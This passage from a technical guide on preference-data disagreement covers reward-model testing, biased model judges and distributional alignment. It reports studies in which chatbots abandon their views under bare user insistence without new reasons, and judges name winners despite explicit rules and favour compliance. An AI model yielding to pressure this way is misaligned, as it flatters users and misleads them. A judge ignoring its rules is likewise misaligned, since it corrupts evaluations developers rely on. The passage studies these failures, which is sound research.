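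The designer should then calculate accuracy for each group, because overall accuracy doesn't show how groups differ. In the headache example, a model that ranks Y above X is 60 per cent accurate overall, but it is right for evaluators 3, 4 and 5 and wrong for evaluators 1 and 2. Low accuracy for a group may also reflect disagreement among its members, because a model without information about individual members can't match all their preferences.

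An apparent difference between groups can be an accident of sampling. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair in MultiPref. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2 per cent of the 2,885 pairs where both crowdworkers agreed and both experts agreed. But if all four evaluators came from a single population that split 80 to 20 on each pair, the groups would still choose opposite winners on 11 per cent of such pairs. Shuffling the evaluators between the groups and recounting would show how much of the difference comes from expertise.

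Jha also found that expert and crowd labels ranked six models in the same order on a leaderboard. Errors on individual pairs had largely cancelled out, and the six models were fairly far apart. Jha estimated an 86 per cent chance that switching between expert and crowd evaluators would move at least one model on a ten-model leaderboard. A stable leaderboard is therefore poor evidence that the labels are reliable enough to train on.

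Even in a well-chosen group, the average judgement can differ from what individual members think. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used the scores that MultiPref evaluators gave on separate criteria, ranking one response above another if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. This ranking contradicted an evaluator's overall choice on 0.6 per cent of 2,707 comparisons when it used her own scores, and on 28.8 per cent when it used the average of other evaluators' scores. The evaluators evidently disagreed about how well a response met each criterion, as well as about which criteria mattered.

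### Ties, unranked pairs and unanimity

The small-improvement test also works on models. When one response in a pair gets a small improvement, the model should rank it higher if evaluators had called the pair equally good, but leave the pair unranked if they had called it incomparable. A model with one score per response can't do both, because any improvement that raises the score breaks a tie.

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark, TradeoffBench, that separates ties from conflicts between criteria. Each response passes or fails each of five criteria, such as correctness and concision. A judge comparing two responses must name a winner if one is better on some criterion and worse on none, answer "equal" if their results are identical, and answer "underdetermined" if each is better on some criterion. The judge may not weight the criteria or count which response wins more of them.

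Six open-weight models, with reasoning switched off, received the result on every criterion and only had to apply the rule. They made no mistakes on pairs with a clear winner or identical results. On the 1,345 pairs with conflicting results, they named a winner between 9 and 81 per cent of the time. In 577 cases a model chose the same response in both orders, and it was always the response that won on more criteria, although the rule forbade deciding by that count.

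Three models with reasoning switched on made only 2 errors in 9,720 judgements of conflicts. Judges did worse when they had to read actual responses. On MultiPref conflicts confirmed by four human raters, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 presentations despite the explicit rule against it, and one open-weight judge did so in 25 of 29. The samples are small, but they suggest that a judge that can follow a rule can still fail to recognise when it applies.

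Testing a partial order requires measuring both the share of pairs it ranks and the share of those rankings that people reject, because an order that ranks almost nothing can have very few errors. When Pan and colleagues allowed limited trade-offs between criteria on another dataset of human ratings, HUMAINE, they ranked 2.5 per cent more of the pairs. People's overall preferences contradicted 3.9 per cent of the new rankings, compared with 0.9 per cent of the rankings that needed no trade-off.

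To test unanimity, the designer collects pairs on which all the evaluators agree and counts how many the model reverses. The set should include close pairs and unusual combinations of features, because those are where the failures occur in the proofs about Pareto optimality. If the model reverses none of 300 randomly chosen pairs, its true reversal rate is probably below 1 per cent. Model judges need the same check. When Pan and colleagues gave the six open-weight judges the response texts instead of the results, their accuracy on pairs with a clear winner fell to between 45 and 75 per cent.

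In the last test, the designer adds padded copies of some responses to the training comparisons, trains again, and counts how many of the original pairs change order. Adding copies of X-like responses in one run and Y-like responses in another shows whether either side can win by repetition.

### Model judges on contested pairs

Many developers use a language model to judge their finished system. Zhang and colleagues tested a widely used judging prompt on pairs of responses that several people had judged. On MultiPref, the judge named a winner about as often for contested pairs (73.8 per cent) as for pairs where people agreed on a preference (73.1 per cent). It also named a winner for 42.6 per cent of the pairs that most people had called ties. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner slightly less often for contested pairs (57.3 per cent) than for pairs where people agreed on a preference (64.6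 per cent), but for contested pairs where people had strong opposing preferences the rate was 65 per cent.

Naming a winner on contested pairs does harm mainly because the judge favours one camp. When one response complied with a request and the other refused, it chose compliance 68 per cent of the time and refusal 18 per cent. On prompts with several possible meanings, answers that covered several readings scored an average of 8.48 out of 10, while requests for clarification scored 6.94. Zhang and colleagues did not collect human scores for those answers, so the gap may partly match what users want. Still, a developer who trains a policy to ask about the user's age and medicines before naming a dose should expect such a judge to mark it down.

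Zhang and colleagues also checked how WildBench's judge handled the 50 prompts that their categorical reward model had rated most divisive, based on how likely people were to give the answers the lowest and highest scores. The judge preferred the complying answer in every dispute about refusal. When a model asked for clarification, it lost in five cases out of six. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from tests of general ability. Removing them makes the overall score fairer but leaves the contested behaviour untested, so a designer should move the prompts to a separate test and score them against the policy's intended behaviour.

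Newer judges have other weaknesses. Jha tested three open-weight models as judges on MultiPref, and swapping the order of the responses reversed their preferences on 24 to 45 per cent of pairs. When Jha changed only the output format, one judge gave the same answer on just 47 per cent of items. A designer should therefore run every pair in both orders and keep the format fixed.

Using several models as judges doesn't recreate a group of evaluators either. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, compared eight recent models. Five of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed more with each other than with the other three. A vote among all eight was less accurate than a single 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences.

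Models acting as judges may reflect disagreement better when they can express uncertainty. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models answered questions about court opinions and dissents and could reply "hard to say". They gave that reply more often when three human evaluators disagreed. Part of this pattern arises because there were only three possible answers, so whenever the evaluators split three ways, one of them had chosen "hard to say". The models may have recognised that a question was difficult rather than that people disagreed about it.

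### How the treatment of disagreement changes a model

Few experiments have tested how these choices affect a trained model. The most direct is by Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. On average, about three people rated each of 1,761 responses, and their ratings differed in 85 per cent of cases. The researchers then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the data.

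| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use the first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53 per cent more than taking a majority vote did. A five-point scale reduced it by 0.242, a three-point scale by 0.225, and a yes-or-no scale by 0.198. The yes-or-no version also left out neutral ratings, so the number of options may not explain the whole difference.

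The choice of evaluators had smaller effects. Models trained on ratings from liberal participants scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on ratings from conservatives, and the difference between training on White and Black participants' ratings was 0.046. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. The training method had a larger effect. On a combined toxicity and emotional awareness dataset, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimization, which scores several sampled answers against each other, reduced it by 0.020.

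Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Their results support this but don't show that the trained models represent disagreement. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, although it gives two ratings of 3 the same label as a 1 and a 5. Dissenting ratings seem to have helped by moving the label, which they can't do under a majority vote. The unanimous version probably also had too little data, since only about 15 per cent of responses qualified.

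The outcome measure also limits the study. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers. It agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time, but it gives a single score for toxicity, which men and women in the study judged differently. Lower toxicity on this measure shows an improvement in safety. The researchers would have had to compare the models' answers with the distribution of people's preferences to learn whether the models reflected the range of views.

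### Testing the policy itself

A reward model can pass every test above and still produce a policy that nearly always gives the same answer, because a low τ turns a narrow majority into near certainty. So the designer also has to sample the policy's answers and compare them with a target written down in advance. If the designer has chosen a proportional rule for the headache prompt, the target is Y in 60 per cent of answers. In a sample of 100 answers, between 50 and 70 Ys would be consistent with that target, given chance variation.

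Training can bring a model's answers closer to a population's. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model on American opinion surveys, using the share of people who chose each answer as the target. On new questions, the average distance between the model's probabilities and people's answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Adjusting a single setting that makes all the model's choices more or less certain was enough to lower it to 0.17, so part of the gain came from correcting the model's overall confidence.

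These were multiple-choice questions, and free text was harder. Even after training on answers from a game show, the model produced none of people's answers to about 20 per cent of new questions. It also lost some creative ability. Improvement on one survey topic carried over only to related topics. A designer therefore needs to test the spread of answers on each important subject and repeat the ordinary tests of ability.

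The test should continue past the first answer, because users push back. Vishwarupe and colleagues had users repeat a contested view more insistently without offering a new reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73.2 per cent of conversations and GPT-4o in 81.4 per cent. Only 18.4 per cent of Claude's revisions and 11.2 per cent of GPT-4o's were based on a new reason. Claude presented its view as one of several in 24.7 per cent of first replies, but in only 11.6 per cent after pushback.

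The researchers also scored each conversation from 0 to 1. A reply earned points only if the model marked its view as partial, named the conflict, and either justified keeping its position or changed it for a reason. Claude averaged 0.21 and GPT-4o 0.14. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves, and the coders counted ambiguous revisions as giving in. The true rates of principled revision may therefore be higher, although the researchers call their figures upper bounds.

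Such pressure can undo a chosen split. If a policy first gives Y to 60 per cent of users, and 73 per cent of those users get X after insisting on a dose, only 16 per cent of all users still get Y. The designer should run each prompt twice, once with bare insistence and once with relevant information, such as the user's age and other medicines, and check that only the information ever changes the answer.

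| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy but high loss on contested pairs | Majority labels, or scores that are too far apart | Train on every judgement to predict shares |
| Correct shares overall but not on individual pairs | The model learned only the average level of disagreement | Test each pair, with more evaluators on a subset |
| Low accuracy for one group | Too little data, or disagreement within the group | Check agreement within the group, then collect more data or model it separately |
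| A small improvement settles an incomparable pair | The data recorded incomparable pairs as ties | Separate the two answers and learn several utilities |
| The model reverses a unanimous preference | Too few comparisons that isolate the relevant difference | Add such comparisons or use a more flexible reward |
| Padded copies change the winner | Training follows the Borda count | Give copies less weight or change the voting rule |
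| A judge's verdict changes with the order | Position bias | Run both orders and treat reversals as undecided |
| The reward model predicts a split but the policy gives one answer | A low τ, or a rule that picks one winner | Change τ or the rule if the target is a mixture |
| The policy gives in to bare insistence | Training rewarded agreement with the user | Train and test on conversations with pushback |
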